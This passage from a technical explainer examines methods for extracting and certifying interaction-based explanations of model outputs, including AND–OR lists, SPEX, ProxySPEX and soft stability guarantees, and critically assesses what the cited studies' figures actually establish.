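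As in the SQuAD experiment, the optimiser may also change each output slightly. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully hidden input. Chen and colleagues use 2%, and two of the 2026 papers use 1%. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* treats this 1% as the guaranteed accuracy of the final list. That is correct for the complete list, but the limit doesn't cover step 5, which comes afterwards.

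### Different lists from the same network

Chen and colleagues extracted a list twice from the same BERT model (an early language model) on the same sentence, starting the optimiser from different values of γ. The 100 largest terms of each kind overlapped by only 21%.

They attribute this to local minima, where an optimiser gets stuck before reaching the best solution. But the quantity in step 4 is convex, because it is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in γ, and no local minimum of a convex function is worse than the best solution. So either the optimiser stopped too early or very different lists give the same smallest total.

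Ties are easy to construct. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score, independently. One list has a term of 1 for each word. Another has an AND term of 1 for the pair and an OR term of 1 for the pair:

a + b = ab + (a or b).

Both lists have two terms and a total size of 2, and both are exact on all four masks. The first list has no interaction between the words, while the second has only interactions. The method provides no basis for choosing between them. Always starting from γ = 0, as Li and Zhang usually do, makes the result repeatable but not uniquely correct.

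Chen and colleagues address this by extracting lists from several networks together. For each set of words, the main penalty applies only to the largest coefficient among the networks, so if one network uses a term, the others can use it with little extra penalty. This produces more shared patterns, but the overlap is partly a product of the method and is therefore weaker evidence that the networks work alike.

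### What three studies from 2026 conclude

Three papers from 2026 use AND–OR lists to study language models, all of them open models and none at the frontier.

Lou and colleagues compared 16 models of up to about 14 billion parameters, in pairs, on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. They chose ten meaningful words in each prompt as the parts and left the other words visible, so each list took 1,024 model calls. They report that an input usually yields 50 to 150 patterns. For a given prediction, two models shared 2 to 22 patterns, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of them. The shared patterns tended to involve fewer words and have larger effects. Among the more advanced models, shared patterns accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that such models are converging on common patterns.

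That percentage compares net totals on the unmasked prompt. If the unshared patterns contribute +10 and −9, they count as 1. Hiding a few words switches off some of these terms but not others, so the rest may not cancel and the percentage may not hold on the other 1,023 masks. The counts suggest that between 3% and 28% of a list was shared, but they also need a baseline. Chen and colleagues got 21% by running one network twice. The two figures use different criteria, but without repeated extractions from each model, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from γ.

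*Reconciling Contradictory Views* tracks the patterns in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The patterns that disappeared were mostly long ones whose effects cancelled out, and most disappeared within about 1,000 training steps. The surviving patterns were shorter, and in most cases patterns shared with a second model made up more than half of their total strength. Later training added many long, cancelling patterns as the gap between training and test error grew. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that a small number of examples is enough.

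The second conclusion is doubtful. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps covered 64,000, more than a full pass through the 58,000 comments in the study's emotion dataset. Training went on for 30 passes, so overfitting is unsurprising. A pattern also counts as removed if its coefficient falls from just above the cut-off to just below it.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 models with up to 72 billion parameters. It compares the lists for the same multiple-choice question under templates that differ only in details such as "Answer:" and "ANSWER::". When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient patterns reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept a similar effect. Even when the answer stayed the same, most patterns were unstable.

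The paper scores each pattern by the size of the change in its coefficient, divided by the average of the coefficient's absolute values before and after. The score is 0 if the coefficient doesn't change and 2, the maximum, if its sign reverses, however small the values are. The models' average scores range from 1.268 to 1.752. Even the lowest average is what we would get if every coefficient shrank to about 22% of its original value. Larger models, fine-tuned models and models given worked examples scored lower, mainly because their short patterns were more stable. The ranking of models hardly changed when the cut-off moved between 5% and 20%.

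This makes reusing a list risky, since changing a colon may be enough to invalidate it. But the study can't show how much of the instability comes from the models, because a small change in their outputs could also make the optimiser switch between nearly tied lists. Comparing the two tables of masked outputs directly would help separate these explanations, as the tables don't depend on γ.

| Study | Parts | Cut-off for a salient term | Reported error of the short list |
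|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 10 words | a parameter, no value given | plots showing a close match |
| *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* | selected words, often fewer than 10 | a parameter, no value given | a histogram concentrated around zero |
| *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* | words of the question and options, 13 in the main example | 10% of the largest, after rescaling | "minimal" with the top 3% or 5% of terms |

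None of these entries is a number an auditor could use. Lou and colleagues also use the same symbol for the complete list and the selected one, so it isn't clear which list their plots show. Chen and colleagues measure the error on every mask, but they include all the terms, so their check doesn't test the effect of truncation.

The top 3% of patterns isn't always a short list. Thirteen words give 2^14 = 16,384 AND and OR coefficients, and 3% of those is about 490.

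### What the dropped terms can add up to

Suppose a list of AND terms for ten words has 1,024 coefficients and we keep the 50 that exceed 5% of the largest. The other 974 could all lie just below the cut-off and have the same sign. On a mask that activates all of them, they would add up to

974 × 0.05 = 48.7

times the largest coefficient. Only one mask activates every AND term, and it is the one that hides nothing. So the worst case falls on the real input, which is the one an auditor cares about most.

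With five of ten words visible, at most 32 AND terms are active, and the dropped ones can add up to no more than 1.6 times the largest coefficient. The sum of dropped OR terms isn't limited in this way, because 992 of the 1,023 possible OR terms are still active. An AND–OR list also has about twice as many coefficients, so its worst case is close to 100 times the largest coefficient.

Real lists are almost certainly much better than this. If the 974 dropped terms had random signs, their sum on the full input would typically be about 1.6 times the largest coefficient, even if every term were at the cut-off, and most are well below it. When Lou and colleagues sorted the coefficients from 20 prompts at a time, the curves dropped sharply and then ran close to zero for every model they plotted.

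But the truncation error can be significant even when a curve is close to zero. A coefficient at 0.5% of the largest looks like zero on such a plot, but 974 such coefficients with the same sign add up to 4.9 times the largest. Lou and colleagues also scale each curve by the largest coefficient in the whole pool of prompts, which makes a prompt with weak patterns look sparser than it is. The curves make a small truncation error plausible, but the error still needs to be measured.

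### What would make the list a certificate

For ten words, the missing measurement needs no further model calls, because the extraction has already produced the outputs for all 1,024 masks. Researchers can compute the short list's prediction for each mask and report its largest difference from the model's output. A statement such as "these 50 terms match the model's output to within 2% of the full gain on all 1,024 masks" would be a certificate without the sparsity theorem. It would apply only to the prompt, model, template and masking method tested, with the unselected words left visible.

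A reader can do part of the check with two model calls, one on the full input and one on the fully masked input. Every term is active on the full input, so the kept coefficients should add up to the difference between the two outputs. Any discrepancy is the truncation error on the full input.

A complete table isn't feasible for longer inputs, so the patterns have to be tested on fresh random masks, as in the 299-mask test for a yes/no decision. For a score, the test counts how often the error exceeds a stated limit. The masks have to be new because the optimiser fitted the coefficients to the old ones.

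Either certificate would let an auditor use the list to predict what the model does when words are hidden. But the auditor could not tell from the certificate which patterns the model uses. In the example of two words that each add 1, the list with no interactions and the list with only interactions would both pass with zero error.

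## SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding parity terms in inputs of a thousand parts

The AND–OR lists cover about ten words because extracting them requires the model's output on every mask, and each additional word doubles the number of model calls.

One way to save calls is to consider only small sets. Methods such as Faith-Banzhaf give every set of up to d parts a coefficient and fit the coefficients by regression to the outputs on a sample of masks. The number of masks stays manageable, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of parts. An input with 20 parts has 21,699 non-empty sets of up to five parts, while one with 1,000 parts has more than 8 trillion. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues note that the standard benchmark for such methods contains no inputs with more than 20 parts.

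SPEX (Spectral Explainer) handles about 1,000 parts because it doesn't check candidate parity terms one by one. It assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few parts, and it chooses the masks so that a decoding algorithm can identify the large terms.

### Why parity terms and not AND terms

The same group first tried this with AND terms. The algorithm in *Learning to Understand* combines many AND coefficients into a small number of sums. It then hides further parts, which removes every AND term that contains them, and infers from the changes which sets contributed to each sum.

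Kang and colleagues prove that if a function has K non-zero AND terms at random positions, the algorithm recovers all of them with a number of model calls proportional to K·n. If the terms also have at most t parts each, with t small, about K·t·log n calls are enough, even with some noise. The probability of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/K. But the noisy version of the theorem assumes that all the non-zero coefficients have the same magnitude, and both versions assume that the terms' positions are unrelated. They acknowledge that words that interact in pairs probably also appear together in larger terms.

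*SPEX* reports that the algorithm fails in practice because noise, including the many small coefficients that the search ignores, adds up in AND coefficients. A parity coefficient is an average, so most of the noise cancels out. For example, if the 256 outputs for all settings of eight switches have independent noise, the noise variance in the AND coefficient for all eight switches is 65,536 times that in a parity coefficient.

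Changing to parity terms made the method work on real models, but the earlier proofs don't cover the new version. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work, so no theorem guarantees that it finds the large terms.

### How SPEX identifies a term

The search has four steps.

To see how folding works, imagine eight switches, each controlling a random half of the parts. A part is visible when an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 2^8 = 256 settings, so 256 model calls give a table of the outputs for every setting. This table has 256 parity coefficients of its own, each the sum of a group of the original coefficients. The 2^n original coefficients fall into these groups as if at random, so if only a few hundred are large, many groups will contain just one large coefficient.

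For example, a single switch can control both "never" and "fails". The output is 0 when both words are hidden and 1 when both are shown, so the small table's coefficients are 1/2 and −1/2. The first is the sum of the original coefficients for the empty set and the pair, −1/4 + 3/4. The second is the sum of the original coefficients for the two single words, −1/4 − 1/4.

**Shifting.** To identify the set T that a lone coefficient F(T) belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 calls with a fixed group of parts toggled in every mask. This reverses the sign of F(T) if the group contains an odd number of T's parts and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If F(T) is the only coefficient in its bucket, checking whether the bucket's value changed sign therefore gives one bit of information about T.

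In the example, toggling "never" gives two outputs of −1, and the first bucket changes from 1/2 to −1. If the bucket contained only one coefficient, its value would have stayed at 1/2 or become −1/2, so it must contain more than one.

**Decoding.** With 1,000 shifts, one for each part, we could read off T directly. If T has at most t parts, about t·log₂ n well-chosen shifts are enough. SPEX takes them from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications, because the small coefficients in a bucket can flip some of the signs. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of parts in T is at most t. With t = 5, this guarantees decoding for a set of three parts with up to two wrong signs, but for a set of five only if every sign is right. SPEX also retries with the most doubtful signs reversed, which can recover some terms beyond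 this limit.

**Message passing.** SPEX folds the function three times with different random switches. Two large terms that share a bucket in one folding will probably be in separate buckets in another. After decoding a term, SPEX subtracts it from its bucket in every folding, which may leave another term alone in one of those buckets. It repeats this until it can decode no more terms.

SPEX makes about C·2^b·t·log n model calls, where C is the number of foldings and b the number of switches. With the paper's settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, an input with 1,000 parts needs about 3 · 256 · 5 · 10 = 38,400 calls. The exact number is 43,008, because the code has to round log n up to 11 and each folding also needs an unshifted table. An input with 500 parts needs only 3,840 fewer calls. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

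### ProxySPEX adds a third assumption

Tens of thousands of calls are too many to explain one output of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that when a set of input parts has a large coefficient, some of its subsets usually do too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large joint coefficient, some of the pairs and single words should also have large coefficients.

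ProxySPEX tested whether the subsets of large parity terms are also large, using 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and captioned images. For each input, SPEX was run until R² exceeded 0.9, and the largest parity terms were kept. For each of these terms, the paper measured the share of sets with one part fewer that were also among the largest. The average share was consistently above 80%. The true rate could be lower, because this average covers only the terms that SPEX found, and SPEX decodes small sets more easily than large ones.

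ProxySPEX runs the model on uniformly random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one part is visible, then splits each branch by another part, and so on. At each step it picks the split that most reduces the error, so it tends to find a pair of parts when one of them already has an effect alone.

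The parity coefficients of a finished tree can be calculated exactly from its splits. Suppose a tree splits on "never" and then on "fails". In the branch where "never" is hidden, the outputs are 0 and −1, so the coefficient of "fails" is 1/2. In the other branch, the outputs are −1 and +1, so the coefficient is −1. The average of the two, −1/4, is the overall coefficient of "fails", and half their difference, 3/4, is the coefficient of the pair. ProxySPEX repeats this calculation from the bottom of each tree to the top, adds up the results and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms fit roughly as well as the full set.

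Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX reaches the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the whole process is only about three times faster for a small sentiment model and five times faster for an image–text model.

The comparison covers film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts, so we don't know the saving at 1,000 parts. Butler and colleagues use between 2 and 8 times n·log n masks in their experiments. With 1,000 parts, that would be about 20,000 to 80,000 masks, and the upper end is well above the 43,008 that SPEX needs.

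Trees also fail when the third assumption is false. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random sets of five parts, without any of their subsets, and the trees fitted it poorly. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that even when the fit is good, the extracted terms are those of the trees and not of the model. Their method can estimate what the trees missed, and it was more accurate than ProxySPEX in tests on 54 datasets. But for larger interactions this correction becomes very noisy as inputs grow, so they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

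### How well the lists predict the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. The first was a set of film reviews, with words as the parts and DistilBERT as the model. The other two were sets of questions, for which the model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from 2024. DROP has questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and its parts were also words. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its parts were sentences.

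The comparison methods were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which score single parts, and three methods that list every set up to a given size. The table shows the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input for some of the length groups.

| Dataset | Parts | SPEX | Best single-part method | Best exhaustive list | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
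| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow | 118 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow | 73 |

The most impressive result is for the longest reviews, where a list of 82 terms predicts the model's output better than a separate number for each of more than 1,000 words. But as reviews get longer, the fit gets worse and SPEX finds fewer terms. It may find fewer because the variance is spread over more terms, so fewer of them stand out from the noise in their buckets. This is more likely than long reviews containing fewer patterns than short ones.

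Kang and colleagues also report that the surrogates for the longest reviews use only about 10^−302 of all possible terms. This small fraction is not evidence of simplicity, because any list of a few hundred terms is a negligible share of 2^1,000.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three datasets and on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs whose parts are image patches and words. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression with one coefficient per part.

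### Removal, annotations and a trolley

R² measures the surrogate's average performance over masks that hide about half the input. The removal test uses masks closer to the real input. It uses the surrogate to choose the r parts whose removal should change the output most, hides them, and measures how much the model's output changes. SPEX did about as well as lists of pairs on film reviews, and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 parts. On longer inputs it outperformed the single-part methods. Removing the parts that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by LASSO.

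Interactions may not always be necessary for choosing important parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads, components inside a language model, that matter for mathematics. Its method ignores interactions and did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, but 500 is only a tenth of the number ProxySPEX usually uses.

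HotpotQA comes with human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. For each of the ten strongest interactions in an input, Kang and colleagues measured the share of its sentences that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than two exhaustive methods that covered sets of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

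However, the score doesn't test whether SPEX found the right combinations, because a single marked sentence gets the same full credit as the complete set. Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise a similar concern in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, noting that the annotations are a flat set while SPEX returns interactions. They add that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets. Yu is also a co-author of *SPEX*.

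One test went beyond masking by replacing words in a modified trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong negative interaction between four words, the two instances of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

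This is better evidence than another R² because it shows that the pattern predicts what happens when someone rewrites the text. But it comes from only one prompt, and it doesn't isolate the four-word term, since the replacement also removes every single-word, pair and three-word effect among those words.

### Converting between parity terms and AND terms

People find AND terms easier to read than parity terms, so SPEX and ProxySPEX convert their results. Let x be 1 when a part is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The parity term for that part is 1 − 2x, and conversely x = (1 − parity)/2. To convert larger terms, we multiply these expressions together:

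- An AND of d parts becomes 2^d parity terms, each with a coefficient of 2^−d or −2^−d.
- A parity term of d parts becomes 2^d AND terms, with coefficients that range in size from 1 to 2^d.

An AND of three parts therefore becomes eight parity terms of size 1/8. A parity term of three parts becomes a constant of 1, three single parts with −2, three pairs with 4, and one triple with −8. For a whole list, the formula is

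I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all sets T that contain S.

For "never" and "fails", the AND coefficient of the pair is 4 · 3/4 = 3, and the coefficient of each single word is −2 · (−1/4 + 3/4) = −1, as before.

A list of K parity terms with at most d parts each becomes at most K·2^d AND terms. For 100 terms, the limit is 800 if d = 3 and 3,200 if d = 5, so a short list is guaranteed to stay short only if d is small. Conversion can add only subsets of the sets already listed, so a list that already contains all those subsets doesn't grow. The property that ProxySPEX relies on therefore also keeps the converted list short.

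Converting the surrogate from parity terms to AND terms doesn't change its predictions, so R² stays the same, but it magnifies errors in the coefficients. An error of 0.01 in the parity coefficient of a five-part set changes that set's AND coefficient by 0.32. Missing terms also cause errors. The surrogate for "never" and "fails" that kept only the constant and the pair had an R² of 0.82. It converts to AND coefficients of 1/2, −3/2, −3/2 and 3, while the model's are 0, −1, −1 and 3. The coefficients in a converted list therefore may not be close to the model's true AND coefficients.

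### What an R² of 0.9 means

If R² is 0.9, the surrogate's mean squared error is a tenth of the variance of the model's output over uniform masks. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a known mean square can be large, shows that the error reaches c times the output's standard deviation on at most a fraction (1 − R²)/c² of masks.

| R² | Error of σ/2 or more | Error of σ or more | Error of 2σ or more |
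|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | at most 40% of masks | at most 10% | at most 2.5% |
| 0.71 | no limit | at most 29% | at most 7.3% |
| 0.48 | no limit | at most 52% | at most 13% |

Errors are probably rarer than this in most cases, since the inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. But without more information, R² provides only these limits.

For a yes/no decision, the surrogate can be wrong only where its error is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold. Suppose the model's score is within σ of the threshold on 20% of masks. With an R² of 0.9, the surrogate then gives the wrong decision on at most 20% + 10% = 30% of masks.

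None of this limits the error on a particular mask, such as the one that hides nothing. That error can matter even for a tiny input. The two-term surrogate for "never" and "fails" predicts 0.5 when both words are visible, but the model outputs 1.

The R² values in the papers are also averages over the inputs in each group, so the fit may be worse for a particular input. An auditor would need the R² for that input, with a confidence interval because it is estimated from a sample of masks.

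A high R² on fresh masks is good evidence that a list works, however it was found. The test doesn't depend on SPEX's assumption that the function is sparse. If 100 terms predict the outputs well on masks that weren't used in the search, then we have found a short list that works on most uniform masks.

A low R² is harder to interpret because it has two possible causes that can't be distinguished from R² alone. The function may be dense, with its variance spread over so many terms that no short list would fit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail in this case. Or the search may have missed a good short list because large terms shared buckets, contained more than five parts, or lacked the subsets that the trees need.

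On HotpotQA inputs with 16 to 31 sentences, an exhaustive list of sets of up to three sentences reached a fit of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX, so SPEX missed something. But the exhaustive list has between 697 and 4,992 coefficients, so its better fit doesn't prove that a better short list exists.

An auditor could test the search without more model calls by adding a parity term of known size to the recorded outputs, running the search again, and checking whether it finds the term. If the search reliably finds small added terms of various degrees but R² remains low, the function is probably dense. If it misses large ones, the low R² is weak evidence about the model.

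## Soft stability: guarantees from counting random masks

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show how to get an error figure for a single input, with a stated confidence, by counting random masks. They apply this method to a single set of input parts that should be enough for the model's prediction, which is a simpler explanation than a list of patterns.

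### Hard and soft stability

Users of LIME and SHAP often keep only the highest-scoring parts of an input as the explanation. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the patches that LIME picks from a photograph are enough for an image classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the classifier's answer to "coral reef". An explanation is probably unreliable if revealing slightly more of the picture changes the answer.

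Let A be the set of parts in the explanation. The explanation is hard stable at radius r if adding up to r parts never changes the model's prediction from A alone. Soft stability replaces this yes/no property with the stability rate τ_r, the share of all such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

In an example on DebugML, the research group's blog, LIME and SHAP select similar-looking patches from the same photograph. At radius 2, the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's. Neither selection is hard stable, so only soft stability distinguishes them.

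Checking hard stability directly takes one model call for every possible set of additions. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation uses 49, 147 are left to add. This gives 10,879 masks to check at radius 2 and about 553 million at radius 5.

### How many masks are enough

The certification algorithm estimates the rate from a sample:

1. Run the model with only A visible and note the predicted class.
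2. Draw a number k between 0 and r, with probability proportional to the number of ways to choose k of the remaining parts. Then make k of those parts visible at random. The weighting makes every permitted mask equally likely.
3. Run the model again and record 1 if the class is the same and 0 if it isn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N results, and report their average.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size. For N independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). This is no more than δ if

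N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 3.00/0.02, or 150 masks, for an estimate within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence. With ε = δ = 0.01, it gives about 26,500. Most of the increase comes from the smaller ε, since raising the confidence to 99% while leaving ε at 0.1 takes only 265 masks.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of parts or on the network, but the guarantee covers only one input, one explanation and one radius. To have 90% confidence that the estimates for 20 radii are all correct, one can divide δ by 20, which doubles the number of masks per radius to 300.

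If no sampled mask changes the prediction, fewer masks are enough. After ln δ / ln(1 − ε) unchanged predictions in a row, we can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that at most a fraction ε of the permitted additions change the prediction. This is the calculation behind the 299-mask test in the first section, and it gives 22 masks for ε = δ = 0.1. Jin and colleagues describe it as certifying hard stability, which overstates the result. At radius 5 in the image above, with ε = 0.01, about 5.5 million permitted masks could still change the prediction.

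The stability rate can also be high when revealing one particular patch always changes the prediction. At radius 1 there are 148 permitted masks, including the one that adds nothing, and only one of them contains that patch. If the other 147 leave the prediction unchanged, the stability rate is 99.3%, even though an opponent could change the prediction by revealing that patch.

Large radii are easy to misread for a different reason. Most subsets of 147 patches contain about half of them, so a random mask at radius 100 typically adds between 60 and 87 patches and almost never adds 100. The rates at radius 100 and 147 are therefore nearly equal. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem by estimating a separate rate for each exact number of added parts and reporting the lowest.

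### Testing a fixed surrogate

The stability rate is also the accuracy of a very simple surrogate, the rule "if all the parts in A are visible, the answer is sea turtle". Hoeffding's inequality applies equally to more complicated surrogates, such as a list of AND and OR terms or the output of SPEX. The auditor writes down the complete list, then draws fresh masks from a stated distribution, runs the model on them and counts how often the list and the model disagree. If they disagree on 530 of 26,492 masks, the true disagreement rate is between 1% and 3% with 99% confidence.

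Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary when disagreements are rare. If a surrogate matches the model on all 150 sampled masks, the inequality bounds the surrogate's error rate at 10% with 90% confidence, while the formula for an unbroken run of matches bounds it at 1.5%.

The auditor must fix the surrogate before drawing the test masks. A list with 150 adjustable coefficients can usually be made to match 150 recorded outputs exactly by solving 150 equations, but it may still be useless on other masks. Choosing among finished lists is also fitting. To pick the best of 1,000 candidate lists on the same masks and keep ε = δ = 0.1 overall, the auditor has to test each list at δ/1,000, which raises the number of masks from 150 to 496. If the auditor revises the list after seeing the result, the auditor must draw new masks to test it.

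The count is valid for any distribution of masks that the auditor can sample from, not only the uniform one. The auditor can also run all 211 nearly complete masks of a 20-part input. But no sample of practical size will reveal a pattern that masks from the chosen distribution almost never trigger.

### Multiplicative smoothing

Two years earlier, *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, by Xue, Alur and Wong, had given true hard-stability guarantees by modifying the model. Their method makes many copies of the input, keeping each visible part with probability λ and hiding it otherwise, and averages the model's class probabilities over the copies.

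Adding a part to the input affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the average for any class can change by at most λ. Each added part can therefore lower the leading class by at most λ and raise the runner-up by at most λ. If their averages are p₁ and p₂, the prediction can't change for any addition of up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

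parts. Averaging over all independent random masks would take 2^n model calls, but the proof only requires that each part stays visible in a share λ of the copies. Xue and colleagues construct 64 masks with this property, so they can compute the average exactly with 64 calls, and their guarantee has no probability of failure.

The method's weakness is that it certifies only a small radius. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is one part at λ = 1/2 and four parts at λ = 1/8. The bound also allows for the worst case, in which adding one part moves every copy that contains it from certainty in one class to certainty in another. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, the radii they found often covered up to half of the input, and they call their certified analysis "quite conservative". The search could have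 missed some harmful additions, but the difference between these radii and the certified ones is large.

DebugML reports that at λ = 1/8, about 20% of the samples from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, kept their original class and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. Each of the 64 patches is 1.6% of the image, so some of these certificates may not cover even one extra patch.

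### Smoothing in the AND expansion

Jin and colleagues no longer need smoothing for their guarantee, but they use Boolean function analysis to study how smoothing affects the model. The parts in a set T all survive the random hiding with probability λ^|T|, so smoothing multiplies the coefficient I(T) in the AND expansion by λ^|T|. At λ = 0.9, a single-part term keeps 90% of its size and a ten-part term keeps 35%. At λ = 0.5, the ten-part term keeps 0.1%.

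Smoothing leaves a parity term over d parts with λ^d of its coefficient and moves the rest to parity terms over smaller subsets of those parts. In both expansions, smoothing weakens the patterns that involve many parts.

Sometimes the meaning depends on those patterns. The AND coefficients are −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and 3 for the two together, so the smoothed score with both words visible is −2λ + 3λ². This is 0.63 at λ = 0.9 but −0.25 at λ = 0.5. For any λ below 2/3, smoothing turns the praise into criticism. A certificate for the smoothed model therefore doesn't apply if a company uses the original one.

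Jin and colleagues also show that instability, 1 − τ_r, is at most Q/γ, where γ is the distance to the decision boundary and Q is a weighted sum of the sizes of AND coefficients. After smoothing, the limit becomes λQ/γ.

The formula for Q wrongly includes only terms made up entirely of added parts. Adding "fails" to "never" changes the score from −1 to +1, but the formula includes only the coefficient of −1 for "fails" and omits the coefficient of 3 for the pair. Including every term with at least one added part repairs the proof and leaves the factor λ unchanged.

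A more serious problem is that the comparison holds γ constant, although smoothing can also move scores closer to the boundary. Suppose a score has only single-part terms and the boundary is at zero. Smoothing then multiplies every score by λ, which changes no decision, so the true stability rate stays the same. The theorem improves a lower bound for a fixed γ, but experiments are needed to determine whether real models become more stable.

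Smoothing doesn't guarantee a short list either. In a ten-part parity term, the AND coefficient for each set of k parts has size 2^k. Smoothing at λ = 0.5 reduces every coefficient to size 1, which leaves 1,024 terms of equal size.

### Results on images and tweets

Jin and colleagues tested three image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. They also tested the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six tasks, such as detecting irony or hate speech. Each explanation was the top quarter of the input's parts, ranked by LIME, by SHAP, by one of two gradient-based methods or at random. Each estimate used 150 masks.

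On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all four methods did better than random selection. On tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. Smoothing cannot certify stability beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), but for RoBERTa its certificates were sometimes competitive at small radii with λ = 1/8.

An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives accuracy figures for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and for tweets that express one of four emotions:

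| λ | Largest radius that smoothing can certify | Accuracy of Vision Transformer on images | Accuracy of RoBERTa on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

In these figures, smoothing with λ = 0.5 nearly doubles the image classifier's error rate, from 10.7% to 19.1%, and gives a certified radius of at most one patch. Jin and colleagues nevertheless count λ = 0.5 as mild smoothing that preserves accuracy.

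The draft plots soft stability rates up to a radius of about 150 for images and 60 for tweets, while the hard certificates stop at 2. This comparison favours soft stability, because a stability rate exists at every radius, even if it is low, whereas a hard certificate must rule out every exception. The tweets in the emotion task also average 28 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a radius of 60 exceeds the length of a typical tweet. For shorter texts, Jin and colleagues extend the curve by repeating its last value.

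Mild smoothing generally improved stability in a test on 200 photographs and 200 longer tweets, with a random quarter of each input's parts as the explanation. The improvement was clearest for two older image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and was larger for RoBERTa than for Vision Transformer. But smoothing multiplies the number of model calls. If each smoothed prediction averages the model's outputs on 32 masked copies, as in this experiment, a test with 150 masks takes 4,800 calls.

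### Stable predictions without a short list

The definition of stability compares each prediction with the one from A alone. An explanation can therefore be stable for a class other than the one the model predicts for the full input. One extra model call on the full input detects this.

The certificate also covers only masks that contain A. If A has 49 patches, a uniform mask contains all of them with probability 2^−49, so the stability rate gives almost no information about the uniform masks used to measure R² for SPEX.

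The model's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated when part of A is hidden. Consider a decision with 20 parts that is "yes" whenever the first part is visible. When the first part is hidden, the decision is "yes" if an odd number of the other 19 are visible and "no" otherwise. The first part alone is a perfectly stable explanation, because revealing any number of other parts never changes the answer. Yet the AND expansion of the decision (with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0) has a non-zero coefficient for all 1,048,575 non-empty sets of parts.

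## Noise stability measured in transformers, and the junta theorem

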